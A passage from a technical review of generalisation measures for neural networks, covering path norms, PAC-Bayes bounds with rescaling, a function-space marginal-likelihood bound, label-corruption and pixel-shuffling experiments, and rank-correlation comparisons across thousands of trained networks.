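The rise in the path norm follows from the theorem if the calculation uses the raw weights. The rise in PACBAYES_ORIG is more surprising because this measure depends on the ratio ‖*w*‖/σ, which should stay constant in a scale-invariant network, where the tolerated noise σ grows in proportion to the size of the weights. The frozen last layer may explain the rise. Its weights do not grow, so it limits σ for the whole network if it receives the same noise as the other layers. A fixed upper limit in the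 search for σ would have a similar effect. In either case, the increase would come from how the measure applies noise, not from PAC-Bayes theory.

### Which solution the optimiser reaches

Even if an experimenter merged all the normalisation into the weights and stopped every run at the same loss, different optimisers could still arrive at different functions, because a network with more weights than examples can fit the training data in many ways. Linear regression is a simple example of how a norm depends on which solution the optimiser finds.

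*Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) considers *n* examples with *d* random inputs each, where *d* is larger than *n*. Each label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Infinitely many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly, and Zhang and Louis take the one with the smallest ℓ*p* norm, where *p* is above 1 and at most 2. The choice of *p* represents the training method's bias towards certain solutions. A value near 1 favours a few large weights, while *p* = 2, which corresponds to ordinary gradient descent from zero, spreads the weight over many inputs. They study the ℓ*r* norm of the chosen vector, where *r* can be smaller than *p*.

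In the simplest case, only one input matters. Its correlation with the labels, summed over the *n* examples, grows in proportion to *n*. The many other inputs correlate with the labels only by chance, so their sums grow as √*n*. The fitted weights are roughly proportional to these sums raised to the power 1/(*p* − 1), which is 10 for *p* = 1.1 and about 1.1 for *p* = 1.9. The relevant input therefore dominates almost immediately when *p* = 1.1, but when *p* = 1.9 the irrelevant inputs dominate until *n* is large.

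Zhang and Louis use the term "elbow" for the sample size at which this changes. By their formula, it is about *d*^(2(*p*−1)/*p*), ignoring constants, when there is one relevant input and little noise. Below the elbow, the norms grow roughly as √*n*. Above it, the ℓ*r* norm levels off if *r* is greater than 2(*p* − 1), and otherwise keeps growing as *n*^(1/*r* − 1/(2(*p*−1))). The table applies these formulas to the ℓ1.1 norm with 50,000 inputs.

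| *p* | Elbow | Threshold 2(*p* − 1) | ℓ1.1 norm above the elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 7 examples | 0.2 | Levels off |
| 1.5 | About 1,400 examples | 1.0 | Levels off |
| 1.9 | About 28,000 examples | 1.8 | Grows as *n*^0.35 |

At 10,000 examples, the same norm has stopped growing for *p* = 1.5 but is still growing for *p* = 1.9, although both solutions fit the same data perfectly. In the experiments, the curves for *p* = 1.5 bent near 1,400 examples, and those for *p* = 1.9 grew roughly as √*n* over the whole range. The growth rate in the last row is less well supported, because the theorem assumes that the number of inputs increases in proportion to *n*, whereas the experiments kept it at 50,000.

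Zhang and Louis also trained diagonal linear networks, in which the weight on each input is a product of one weight per layer. Here the size of the initial weights takes the place of *p*. Initial weights of about 0.001 behave like *p* = 1.1, and weights of about 0.23 behave like *p* = 1.9.

The learning rate barely affected the norm in these networks when the labels were exact. When the labels contained noise, a higher rate made the ℓ1.1 norm rise for longer and moved the elbow to larger sample sizes. At the highest noise level, the norm grew over the whole range of sample sizes at a learning rate of 0.1, but at 0.001 it rose and then fell back towards a plateau. Zhang and Louis suggest that large steps and noisy gradients keep the weights fluctuating, which spreads weight onto irrelevant inputs. The example shows that noisy labels can make a norm's trend depend on the learning rate, although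 the noise here is a random amount added to a numerical label rather than label corruption.

### Path norms of ResNet-50 as the training set grows

Zhang and Louis measured similar curves for ResNet-50, using between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images with true labels.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
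| Adam | 0.01 | Around 0.1, with rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude |

Changing the setting barely affected test error. Zhang and Louis suggest that the optimiser and learning rate select different kinds of interpolating network, much as *p* selects different solutions in regression.

This step from linear models to deep networks is a conjecture. The theorem covers linear models with squared loss, and the regression paper leaves classification losses and nonlinear networks to future work. The shapes of the curves also do not match closely. The regression theory mainly predicts norms that grow or level off, but the path norm of ResNet-50 fell in two of the three settings. The path norm formula divides by √*n*, but this accounts for a factor of only 22 between 100 and 50,000 images.

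The analogy also does not explain the most puzzling result, which is that the ResNet-50 networks had nearly the same test error. In regression with one relevant input, solutions with different *p* do not predict equally well. Differences in scale could produce such curves too, if the calculation did not fully remove the effect of normalisation. Repeating the runs with merged weights and a common training loss would show how much of the difference remains to be explained by the optimiser's preferences.

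### Is sensitivity to the optimiser a fault?

Some researchers would expect a good measure to depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function training produces. Soudry and colleagues emphasise that convergence to the largest-margin direction is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam have a different bias. A measure that did not reflect such differences could leave out information that matters in practice.

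Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond when training finds a meaningfully different function. They object to measures that change a lot when predictions and test error hardly change. The learning-rate theorem is their best evidence, since the two runs it compares have identical predictions. Swapping SGD for Adam is weaker evidence, because two networks with equal test error can make their mistakes on different images. The path norm might reflect a real difference between those networks, but it would not be a difference in generalisation, which the path norm is supposed to measure.

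Others blame crude versions of the measures and expect better behaviour from refined ones that account for margins, normalise for scale or measure distance from the initial weights. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested refined versions and still found reversals. They offer their tests as a standard for new measures and do not argue for abandoning measures of trained networks. The reply is fair, but it groups together refinements that address different causes.

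### What the usual remedies remove

Dividing the norm by the margin removes the scale of the scores. This works in the long run for the linear classifiers that Soudry and colleagues studied, because the norm and the margin both grow as ln *t* and their ratio converges to the length of *ŵ*. The error shrinks only as 1/ln *t*, so halving the error left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. For ResNet-50, the division helped little. Under SGD, the divided path norm was about ten times smaller than the raw one at each training set size, but both changed with training set size in much the same way.

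Stopping every run at the same training loss also makes the scores comparable and prevents longer training from inflating them. Zhang and Louis similarly recommend comparing networks at the first epoch with 100% training accuracy. Neither rule removes differences in weight scale that normalisation cancels out in the network's output. At a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was several hundred under SGD but no more than about 1 under Adam, so a common milestone would not have brought the two close together.

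Measuring distance from initialisation removes the random starting weights from the norm, but not any later growth. In Zhang and Louis's runs, the distance kept increasing after interpolation under Adam and stayed level under SGD. Under an exponentially growing learning rate, the distance would increase almost as fast as the weights, because the starting point is fixed.

The learning rate also affects how the distance changes as the training set grows. When ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the distance stayed nearly constant over a wide range of training set sizes and then fell sharply. At 0.01, it declined smoothly. Test accuracy followed a similar course at both learning rates.

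### PAC-Bayes bounds minimised over rescalings

Rescaling a hidden unit by increasing its incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing weights to compensate changes ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds but not path norms. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove this dependence on scale by searching for the rescaling that gives the smallest bound.

Searching over posteriors is valid because the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for all of them at once. Rescaling every network in a posterior gives another posterior with the same distribution over functions, so the training and test errors are unchanged and only the KL divergence differs.

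For example, suppose a single hidden unit has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. The prior is centred at zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the posterior adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each weight, so the KL divergence is 56 nats. Multiplying the incoming weight and its noise by 0.102, and dividing the outgoing weight and its noise by the same number, gives weights of 1.02 and 0.98. The function is the same, but the KL divergence falls to 7.1 nats.

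A full network needs one scaling factor for each hidden unit. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that, with a Gaussian prior centred at zero, there is exactly one best set of factors. Their algorithm updates one factor at a time, using a formula for its best value given the others, and always converges to that set. In a layered network, it can update the factors in every second layer simultaneously.

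Comparing the prior and posterior distributions of the path values and weight signs could, in principle, give an even smaller divergence. Together, the path values and signs determine the function and do not change under rescaling, and the resulting divergence is never larger than the smallest one that rescaling can reach. However, the exact divergence is impractical to compute beyond toy examples because path values are products of Gaussian variables and different paths share weights.

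The experiments covered perceptrons with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights on MNIST, and a convolutional network with about 5.2 million weights on CIFAR-10. Rescaling typically reduced the KL divergence to a quarter of its original value. Since the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound varies roughly with the square root of the divergence, the bounds were typically about half as large. Some previously vacuous bounds fell below 100%.

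Part of this gain probably comes from a poor match between the prior and the weights. The MNIST experiments used a prior standard deviation of 1 and posterior noise of 0.03. With these settings, a hidden unit with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, all of typical size 0.05, has a KL divergence of about 2,390 nats. The best rescaling multiplies the incoming weights by 17 and reduces the divergence to about 580 nats. But a prior standard deviation of 0.06 would give about 530 nats without rescaling. An experimenter can choose that value from a list fixed in advance, which adds a few nats. The CIFAR-10 experiment is a better test in this respect because it varied the prior's standard deviation between 0.01 and 1.

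Rescaling removes one source of arbitrary variation from the bound, but the scores can still grow after interpolation, and different optimisers can still find different functions. The convolutional network had no batch normalisation, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with the hidden scale that normalisation creates. Rouchouse and colleagues report no results for corrupted labels. Their calculations ran on a laptop, and all the CIFAR-10 bounds took about four hours, so repeating them at several levels of corruption would need little compute.

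## A PAC-Bayes bound on functions instead of weights

Rescaling removes one way that a single function can have several KL divergences. Valle-Pérez and Louis removed all of them in 2020 by placing the prior and posterior on functions instead of weights. In their experiments, their marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound rose with label corruption. Its value doesn't depend on the optimiser or learning rate, but it doesn't depend on the trained network either, so what it measures is debatable.

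### The bound and where it comes from

A network's weights are random before training, so each function it could compute has some probability, and these probabilities form the prior *P*. The marginal likelihood, *P*(*S*), is the probability that a randomly initialised network fits all *n* training labels, including the wrong ones, without training. The posterior is the prior restricted to functions that fit all these labels, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

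For two classes, the bound on a function drawn from this posterior is

−ln(1 − test error) < (ln(1/*P*(*S*)) + ln *n* + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (*n* − 1).

The bound may fail for a share δ of possible training sets and, on the remaining sets, for a share γ of the posterior. With 10,000 examples and both set to 5%, the last three terms in the numerator add up to 15 nats. The value therefore depends almost entirely on ln(1/*P*(*S*)), which can be thought of as the code length of the labels in nats. A bound of 10% on test error requires a code length of about 1,040 nats, or a marginal likelihood of about 10^−452.

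Most of the derivation uses the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem. Every function that fits the labels is 1/*P*(*S*) times as probable under the posterior as under the prior, where *P*(*S*) is the total prior probability of those functions, so the KL divergence is ln(1/*P*(*S*)). The training error is zero, and the binary kl between zero and a test error *p* is −ln(1 − *p*). Substituting these values into the theorem bounds the posterior's average test error. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) applied this bound to neural networks.

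The 2020 version covers a single draw from the posterior. Its proof is easiest to follow for an error level ε fixed in advance:

1. A function with test error ε fits *n* independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^*n*.
2. Averaged over training sets, the functions that have an error of at least ε but still fit the labels therefore have a total prior probability of at most (1 − ε)^*n*. By Markov's inequality, this total exceeds (1 − ε)^*n*/δ for at most a share δ of training sets.
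3. Restricting the prior to functions that fit divides all their probabilities by *P*(*S*). The bad functions then make up at most (1 − ε)^*n*/(δ*P*(*S*)) of the posterior.
4. Setting this share equal to γ and solving for ε gives the bound, except that it has *n* instead of *n* − 1 and no ln *n* term.

Those two small changes are needed because ε depends on *P*(*S*), which nobody knows before seeing the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis handle this with a lemma from McAllester's original work.

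The theorem as stated assumes that some function determines the labels exactly. The steps above also work for randomly flipped labels, provided "test error" means error on labels corrupted in the same way.

### Why functions cost less than weights

Suppose a network has four weight settings with equal prior probability, and two of them compute the same function. A posterior concentrated on one of those two settings has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The function has a prior probability of one half, so a posterior concentrated on the function has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that moving from weights to functions never increases the divergence.

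In a real network, the function-based posterior can be far closer to the prior than a Gaussian around one trained network. Reordering the hidden units gives a huge number of copies of almost every solution, and many other weight settings also fit the training labels. The function-based posterior includes all of these settings, while the Gaussian covers very few.

This would not help if the prior gave every labelling the same probability. There are 2^*n* ways to label *n* images with two classes, so each labelling would have a negative log probability of *n* ln 2 nats, and the bound would be about 50% for every data set. The bound can be lower only if random networks tend to produce the kind of labelling that real data have.

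Valle Pérez and colleagues tested for such a preference in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They sampled up to 10 billion random weight settings. If all functions were equally probable, even one repeat would be extremely unlikely, but some functions appeared many times. All the frequent ones were simple, meaning that their lists of outputs could be compressed well.

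### Estimating the marginal likelihood with a Gaussian process

A probability of 10^−452 is too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting, so the calculation uses a Gaussian approximation for wide networks. Each output sums contributions from many hidden units, and as the width grows, the outputs for any set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution. In the limit, the distribution over functions is a Gaussian process, whose kernel gives the covariance between the outputs for each pair of images.

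With two classes, the label depends only on whether the output is positive. The marginal likelihood is then the probability that *n* correlated Gaussian numbers all have the required signs. For two images whose outputs have a correlation of 0.9, the probability that both outputs are positive is 0.43, and the probability that only the first is positive is 0.07. The marginal likelihood is therefore higher when similar images have the same label.

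Valle-Pérez and Louis compute the estimate in two steps:

1. *Kernel.* Fully connected ReLU networks have an exact formula. For more complicated architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis draw random networks, one for every ten training examples, and average the products of their last-layer activations for each pair of images.
2. *Probability of the signs.* No formula exists for thousands of images. Expectation propagation, a standard approximation, replaces each requirement on a sign with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn until they are consistent.

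The second step takes time proportional to *n*³, which limits the method to roughly 100,000 examples.

Real networks have finite width, so the Gaussian process only approximates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the approximation by drawing 10 million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units and counting how often each labelling of ten MNIST images occurred. The frequencies agreed very well with the Gaussian process, but the test used only ten images, while the experiments use thousands.

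Expectation propagation is harder to check. On 1,000 images, its log-probabilities differed from those of a cruder approximation by less than about 10%. If the true negative log-probability were 10% higher than an estimate of 1,040 nats, the bound would rise from 10.0% to 10.9%. For random labels, the same relative error would raise it from 50% to 53%. Valle Pérez and colleagues also report that expectation propagation seems to overestimate probabilities, which would make the computed bounds too low. The theorem is rigorous, but the published values are estimates of the bound, so they do not guarantee a limit on the error.

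### How much corrupted labels must cost

The prior's probabilities for the 2^*n* possible labellings add up to 1. If the labels are random, their average negative log probability is smallest when the prior gives every labelling the same probability, and it then equals *n* ln 2. For 10,000 images this is 6,931 nats, which gives a bound of about 50%. No architecture can do better on average, because making some labellings more probable leaves less probability for the others.

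A lucky draw of labels is very unlikely to avoid this limit. The chance that random labels require at least *t* fewer nats than *n* ln 2 is at most e^(−*t*), which is below one in a billion for *t* = 21. A bound of 10% on true labels must therefore rise to at least about 50% when all the labels become random.

For partial corruption with flip rate *r*, the average complexity term is at least *n* times the entropy of *r* in nats, −*r* ln *r* − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). The table applies this to 10,000 images.

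| Corruption share | Flip rate | Minimum average cost | Bound at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1,985 nats | 18% |
| 20% | 10% | 3,251 nats | 28% |
| 40% | 20% | 5,004 nats | 39% |
| 60% | 30% | 6,109 nats | 46% |
| 80% | 40% | 6,730 nats | 49% |
| 100% | 50% | 6,931 nats | 50% |

The minimum rises steeply at first and then levels off. It forces an increase only if the value for the true labels is below it. For a data set whose true labels already give 6,600 nats, the minimum doesn't exceed that value until about three quarters of the labels have been redrawn. Any earlier increase has to come from the network's bias towards the original labels over corrupted ones.

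### Results on corrupted labels

Valle Pérez and colleagues computed the 2018 version for 10,000 images each from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two. They trained a convolutional network with four hidden layers and a fully connected network with one, both to zero training error. The table shows their results for true labels. The last column gives the approximate cost implied by each bound.

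| Data | Network | Test error | Bound | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% | 1,400 nats |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% | 1,800 nats |
| FashionMNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% | 1,900 nats |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% | 2,100 nats |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% | 6,600 nats |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% | 7,300 nats |

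With more corrupted labels, the bounds and test error rose for all three data sets, and the marginal likelihood fell by many orders of magnitude. For MNIST, the marginal likelihood had to fall because random labels set a minimum for its negative logarithm. With the true labels, the convolutional network's value was about 1,400 nats, and redrawing only 7% of the labels raises the minimum above that.

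The bound has much less room to rise on CIFAR-10. For the fully connected network, the estimated negative log probability of the true labels is higher than the 6,931 nats under a prior that gives every labelling equal probability. The bound is then no better than guessing, although the trained network had only 34% error. A 5% error in the approximation would be enough to explain the excess over 6,931 nats.

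Valle-Pérez and Louis repeated the corruption experiment in 2020 with the single-draw bound, again on 10,000 images from each data set. They used a four-layer convolutional network without pooling and a two-layer fully connected network. The bound rose with test error as corruption increased, and it kept the three data sets in the right order. They plotted these results as curves but did not list the values.

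In 2025, Zhang and Louis computed the bound for ResNet-50 on 10,000 two-class FashionMNIST images. The bound rose smoothly with each increase in label corruption. In the same experiment, changing the learning rate reversed the path norm's trend.

Valle-Pérez and Louis describe the test data only as the full test set, and neither they nor Zhang and Louis specify whether they corrupted the test labels. This affects how tight the bound looks at intermediate levels of corruption. Suppose a network has 20% clean test error after half the labels have been redrawn. Its noisy test error is 35%, so a bound of 45% would be 10 points too high for noisy labels but appear 25 points too high on a plot of clean error. The conclusion that the bound and test error rise together holds either way.

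Valle-Pérez and Louis describe two other bounds based on very wide networks that also increased with label corruption on MNIST. Both use the neural tangent kernel, which governs how the outputs of such a network change during training. However, one of them was close to 100% once more than 20% of the labels were corrupted, so it had little room to rise further.

### Why the bound is looser on true labels

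The marginal likelihood is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Each factor is the chance that a function drawn from the posterior given the earlier examples predicts the next label correctly. When errors are small, the negative log of the marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the sum of the expected test errors at every training set size from zero to *n* − 1, and the bound is roughly their average.

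If the labels are random, the error is 50% at every training set size, so the average equals the current error. On true labels, the average exceeds the current error because it includes the larger errors made with few examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that if test error falls in proportion to *n*^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the bound eventually exceeds the test error by a constant factor. Under a further condition on the variance of the errors, that factor is 1/(1 − α), or 2 when α is 0.5.

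In the results above, the convolutional network's bound was about six times its test error on MNIST but only 1.5 times on CIFAR-10, where error falls more slowly as the training set grows. The bound therefore becomes relatively tighter as labels become noisier, so its rise understates the relative rise in error.

### Telling data sets apart

Corruption changes the labels artificially, so Zhang and Louis also compared data sets of different natural difficulty. They trained ResNet-50 with the same settings on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using training sets of various sizes. Test error was lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it fell fastest on MNIST as the training set grew.

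PACBAYES_ORIG had nearly the same value for all three data sets, whether Zhang and Louis trained with Adam or SGD. The marginal-likelihood bound ranked the data sets correctly and also reproduced the different rates at which error fell. Zhang and Louis used two-class versions of the data for the marginal-likelihood bound only, so the comparison isn't entirely like for like. The ranking is still convincing, because the test errors differed clearly even with the classes merged.

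PACBAYES_ORIG can stay flat as labels are corrupted because its KL divergence is so large that differences in the labels barely affect it, and it probably fails here for the same reason. For ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST images, its values of 4.4 to 15.4 correspond to a KL divergence of 39 to 474 nats per example. Under the function-based prior, the negative log probability of the same labels was about 0.1 nats per example.

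### Shuffled pixels

Zhang and Louis then destroyed the relationship between images and labels without changing any labels. They trained a fully connected network and ResNet-50 on 10,000 two-class MNIST images in three conditions: with the original pixels, with the same shuffle applied to every training and test image, and with independent random shuffles. The ranges in the table cover two optimisers and two rules for when to stop training.

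| Network | Pixels | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound | Path norm | PACBAYES_ORIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | 3.1–3.4% | 14.2% | 0.080–0.379 | 1.19–1.54 |
| Fully connected | Same shuffle | 3.2–3.4% | 14.2% | 0.080–0.314 | 1.18–1.56 |
| Fully connected | Independent shuffles | 48.8–49.8% | 53.2% | 0.105–6.63 | 1.79–2.40 |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% | 0.022–2,980 | 4.4–15.4 |
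| ResNet-50 | Same shuffle | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% | 0.016–3,375 | 3.9–13.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Independent shuffles | 43.7–46.0% | 50.4% | 0.081–117 | 4.1–13.8 |

A fully connected network's architecture doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so applying the same shuffle to every image gives it an equivalent task. The kernel depends only on the lengths of the image vectors and the angles between them, which the shuffle doesn't change, so the bound had to stay at 14.2%. Convolutional layers do rely on neighbouring pixels, and for ResNet-50 the same shuffle raised both the test error and the bound.

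Shuffling each image's pixels independently left almost nothing to learn, and the bound rose above 50% for both networks. The bound uses only the training images, and shuffling them all in the same way cannot change its value for the fully connected network. The rise to 53.2% therefore implies that each training image was shuffled differently.

The weight-based measures did better on this test than the wide ranges suggest. For the fully connected network, every value of PACBAYES_ORIG after independent shuffles was higher than any value before them. The path norm also rose in all four training set-ups, though two of its values on shuffled images were lower than some of its values on the originals.

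Both measures failed with ResNet-50. As the signal disappeared, PACBAYES_ORIG fell in all four set-ups and the path norm fell in three, in one case from 2,980 to 117. These results are stronger evidence against the two measures than their sensitivity to the optimiser, because the training method stays fixed in each comparison while test error rises from about 2% to about 45%.

### Does the bound describe the trained network?

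The bound has the same value for every network with a given architecture and training set, even an untrained one. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that this is largely why it passes their tests of stability under changes of optimiser and learning rate. Stability alone is weak evidence for the bound, since the number of weights is equally stable, but the bound also changes correctly when the data change.

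The theorem covers functions drawn from the posterior, but real networks are trained with an optimiser. For the small network with seven inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that Adam and a variant of SGD reached particular functions with probabilities close to the posterior probabilities estimated with a Gaussian process, though with some scatter. Plain SGD did not reach zero training error on this task. Valle-Pérez and Louis also cite a 2020 study they co-wrote with Mingard and others, which found similar agreement for neural networks more generally.

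The agreement can be approximate. Suppose training is at most a million times as likely as the posterior to produce any given set of functions. The bound then still holds for the trained network if γ is made a million times smaller, which adds 13.8 nats to the numerator. With 10,000 examples, that would raise a bound of 10% by about 0.1 percentage points.

Someone can deliberately make training depart much further from the posterior. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe work by Wu and colleagues (2017), who used an attack data set to raise a standard network's test error from a few per cent to nearly 100%. The bound for the original training set is the same for such a network as for an ordinary one that fits the same labels. Measures computed from the weights could in principle detect the difference.

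Another objection is that the kernel is fixed before training, so the bound cannot reflect any improvement from features, the patterns that hidden layers learn to detect. The bound also assumes infinite width, so it cannot explain why test error changes with width. Zhang and Louis agree that feature learning matters and that finite networks can outperform their Gaussian-process limits. They use the bound as a reference for judging other measures. If the bound stopped following test error on a task where feature learning is essential, while a measure of the trained weights still followed it, they would count that in favour of the weight-based measure.

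Critics could also say that the bound measures how well a Gaussian process would do on the data, and that networks merely do well or badly on the same data sets. Zhang and Louis reply that Gaussian processes closely match networks on the data sets they tested. That makes the bound a reasonable predictor on those data sets, but it doesn't show that networks and Gaussian processes generalise through the same mechanism. The experiments on corrupted labels can't show whether they do, because corrupting the labels makes prediction harder for any method.

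Louis co-wrote the 2018 and 2020 papers on the bound and also the 2025 comparison in which it performs best. The choice of tests may therefore favour it, although the argument about the bound's minimum value for random labels doesn't depend on experiments.

### Marginal likelihood as a guide to generalisation

Statisticians have long used the marginal likelihood to choose between models. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts new data.

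The two can disagree because the marginal likelihood depends partly on how well the model predicts the first few examples. A model whose prior spreads probability over many functions predicts those examples badly, but it may learn quickly and end up with the better posterior. In one of Lotfi and colleagues' comparisons, the model that generalised better had the higher marginal likelihood when there were fewer than 50 examples or more than 296, but the lower one in between.

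Lotfi and colleagues also found that the marginal likelihood could be negatively correlated with test performance across neural network architectures. Adjusting a single scale for the prior made the correlation positive for ResNets but not for other convolutional networks. Valle-Pérez and Louis had found that their bound ranked architectures reasonably well on five data sets with 15,000 training examples. The results may disagree because Lotfi and colleagues approximated the marginal likelihood from the curvature of the loss around trained weights instead of using the infinite-width limit.

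*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) replies that a high marginal likelihood guarantees good performance on new data, through PAC-Bayes theorems, and describes the debate as far from concluded. Lotfi and colleagues accept that such theorems exist but point out that the prior must be fixed before seeing the data. Choosing the best of 19 architectures adds only about 3 nats. But tuning a continuous setting of the prior to maximise the marginal likelihood searches infinitely many priors, so the guarantee no longer applies.

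They suggest leaving out the early examples. Their conditional marginal likelihood uses part of the training set to update the prior, then measures the probability of the remaining labels. It followed test performance more closely in their experiments, and the corresponding PAC-Bayes bound is often tighter. Like certificates with trained priors, it is also closer to testing on held-out data.

These criticisms mainly concern comparisons between different priors on the same data. A label-corruption experiment changes only the labels and keeps the architecture and prior fixed, so a poor prior affects the bound at every level of corruption. The criticisms therefore matter more when someone uses the bound to choose an architecture than when they use it to track the effect of wrong labels.

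## Scoring the measures across many trained networks

Large comparisons of generalisation measures keep the labels fixed and vary the training settings. They train hundreds or thousands of networks, compute every measure for each network, and then score each measure.

### Rank correlation, sign error and spread

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares two orderings. A pair of networks is in the right order if the one with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Suppose four networks have gaps of 10, 14, 18 and 25 points, and a measure gives them values of 2, 5, 4 and 9. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so τ is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. A measure that puts every pair in the right order has a τ of 1, one unrelated to the gap has a τ of about 0, and one that reverses the order has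 a τ of −1.

If deeper networks generalise better, a measure that reflects only depth can have a high τ because it will put many pairs in the right order. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a controlled score, Ψ. They compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, such as the learning rate, average the results for that setting, and then average over settings. In their data, a measure that followed depth perfectly but was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36 and a Ψ of only 0.11.

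*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, uses the sign error, the share of pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order. They compute it separately for each environment, meaning a choice of two training configurations that differ in one setting. They judge the measure by its worst sign error in any environment, because an average can hide failures. For example, if a measure misorders 5% of the pairs in one environment, 10% in another and all of them in a third, its average sign error is 38%, but its worst is 100%.

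The third score measures stability. Zhang and Louis take pairs of networks with almost the same test error, calculate the difference between the logarithms of the measure's values for each pair, and use the median difference as the score. Suppose three networks have test errors of 8.0%, 8.3% and 8.8%, and a measure gives them values of 10, 20 and 80. The values in the three pairs differ by factors of 2, 4 and 8, so the median factor is 4 and the score is ln 4, or 1.39.

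### Rank correlations for 40 measures

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. For each of the 2,187 combinations, they trained a convolutional network of a design called Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10 until the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. Including repeats and further runs on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained more than 10,000 networks.

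Even an excellent measure could not score 1, because many networks had almost equal gaps. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues scored the true gap after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The result is in the last row of the table.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, τ | CIFAR-10, Ψ | SVHN, τ | SVHN, Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| PACBAYES_ORIG | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
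| PACBAYES_INIT | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| PACBAYES_MAG_FLATNESS | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Worst-case sharpness, magnitude-aware | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Parameter count | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| True gap with noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

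A τ of 0.37 means about 69% of pairs are in the right order. The path norm was therefore moderately informative, roughly level with the better PAC-Bayes measures. The best measure was the magnitude-aware version of worst-case sharpness, which no bound supports. Measuring distance from the initial weights made the PAC-Bayes measure worse here, although it gives much better certificates.

Many norm measures correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, so networks with larger norms tended to generalise better. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, partly explains this. More dropout usually reduced the gap but also increased the norms.

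Jiang and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that a training setting separately affects both the measure and the gap. Once one or two settings are known, some uncertainty remains about the ordering of the gaps. They calculated the fraction of this uncertainty that a measure's ordering removes, and took the lowest value. The path norm scored 0.024, PACBAYES_ORIG 0.023 and magnitude-aware sharpness 0.054. The spectral bound scored 0.036, higher than the first two, because this test ignores direction, so a measure that reliably orders the gaps backwards can score as well as one that orders them correctly. Dziugaite and colleagues object that a third setting could still be responsible for the association when only two are held fixed.

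### How much of the path norm's score comes from depth

The path norm's correlation with the gap was 0.93 when only depth varied. When only one of the other six settings varied, the correlation averaged 0.21 and ranged from 0.05 for the learning rate, which is little better than chance, to 0.34 for weight decay.

The path norm's overall τ of 0.37 on CIFAR-10 is almost the same as the 0.36 for a measure that reflects only depth. On SVHN, ordering the networks from deepest to shallowest gives a τ of 0.62, better than the path norm's 0.56.

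Two measures based on Frobenius norms differ only in how they treat depth. The plain product over layers had a τ of −0.30. Taking a root that depends on the number of layers, and multiplying by that number, raised τ to 0.42. The two versions had identical correlations for the six other settings, so the whole improvement came from comparing networks of different depths. A label-corruption experiment makes no such comparisons, because all its networks have the same depth.

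Jiang and colleagues write that the path norm correlated positively with the gap for every setting. That is true in their main table, where the correlation for dropout is 0.27, but a fuller table in the appendix puts it at −0.19. The appendix table lists a Ψ of 0.28 for the path norm.

### No measure survives the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues trained Network-in-Network models by SGD with momentum, varying the learning rate, depth, width, training set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the 1,000 configurations. Each environment compares the ten networks from one configuration with the ten from another, giving 100 pairs.

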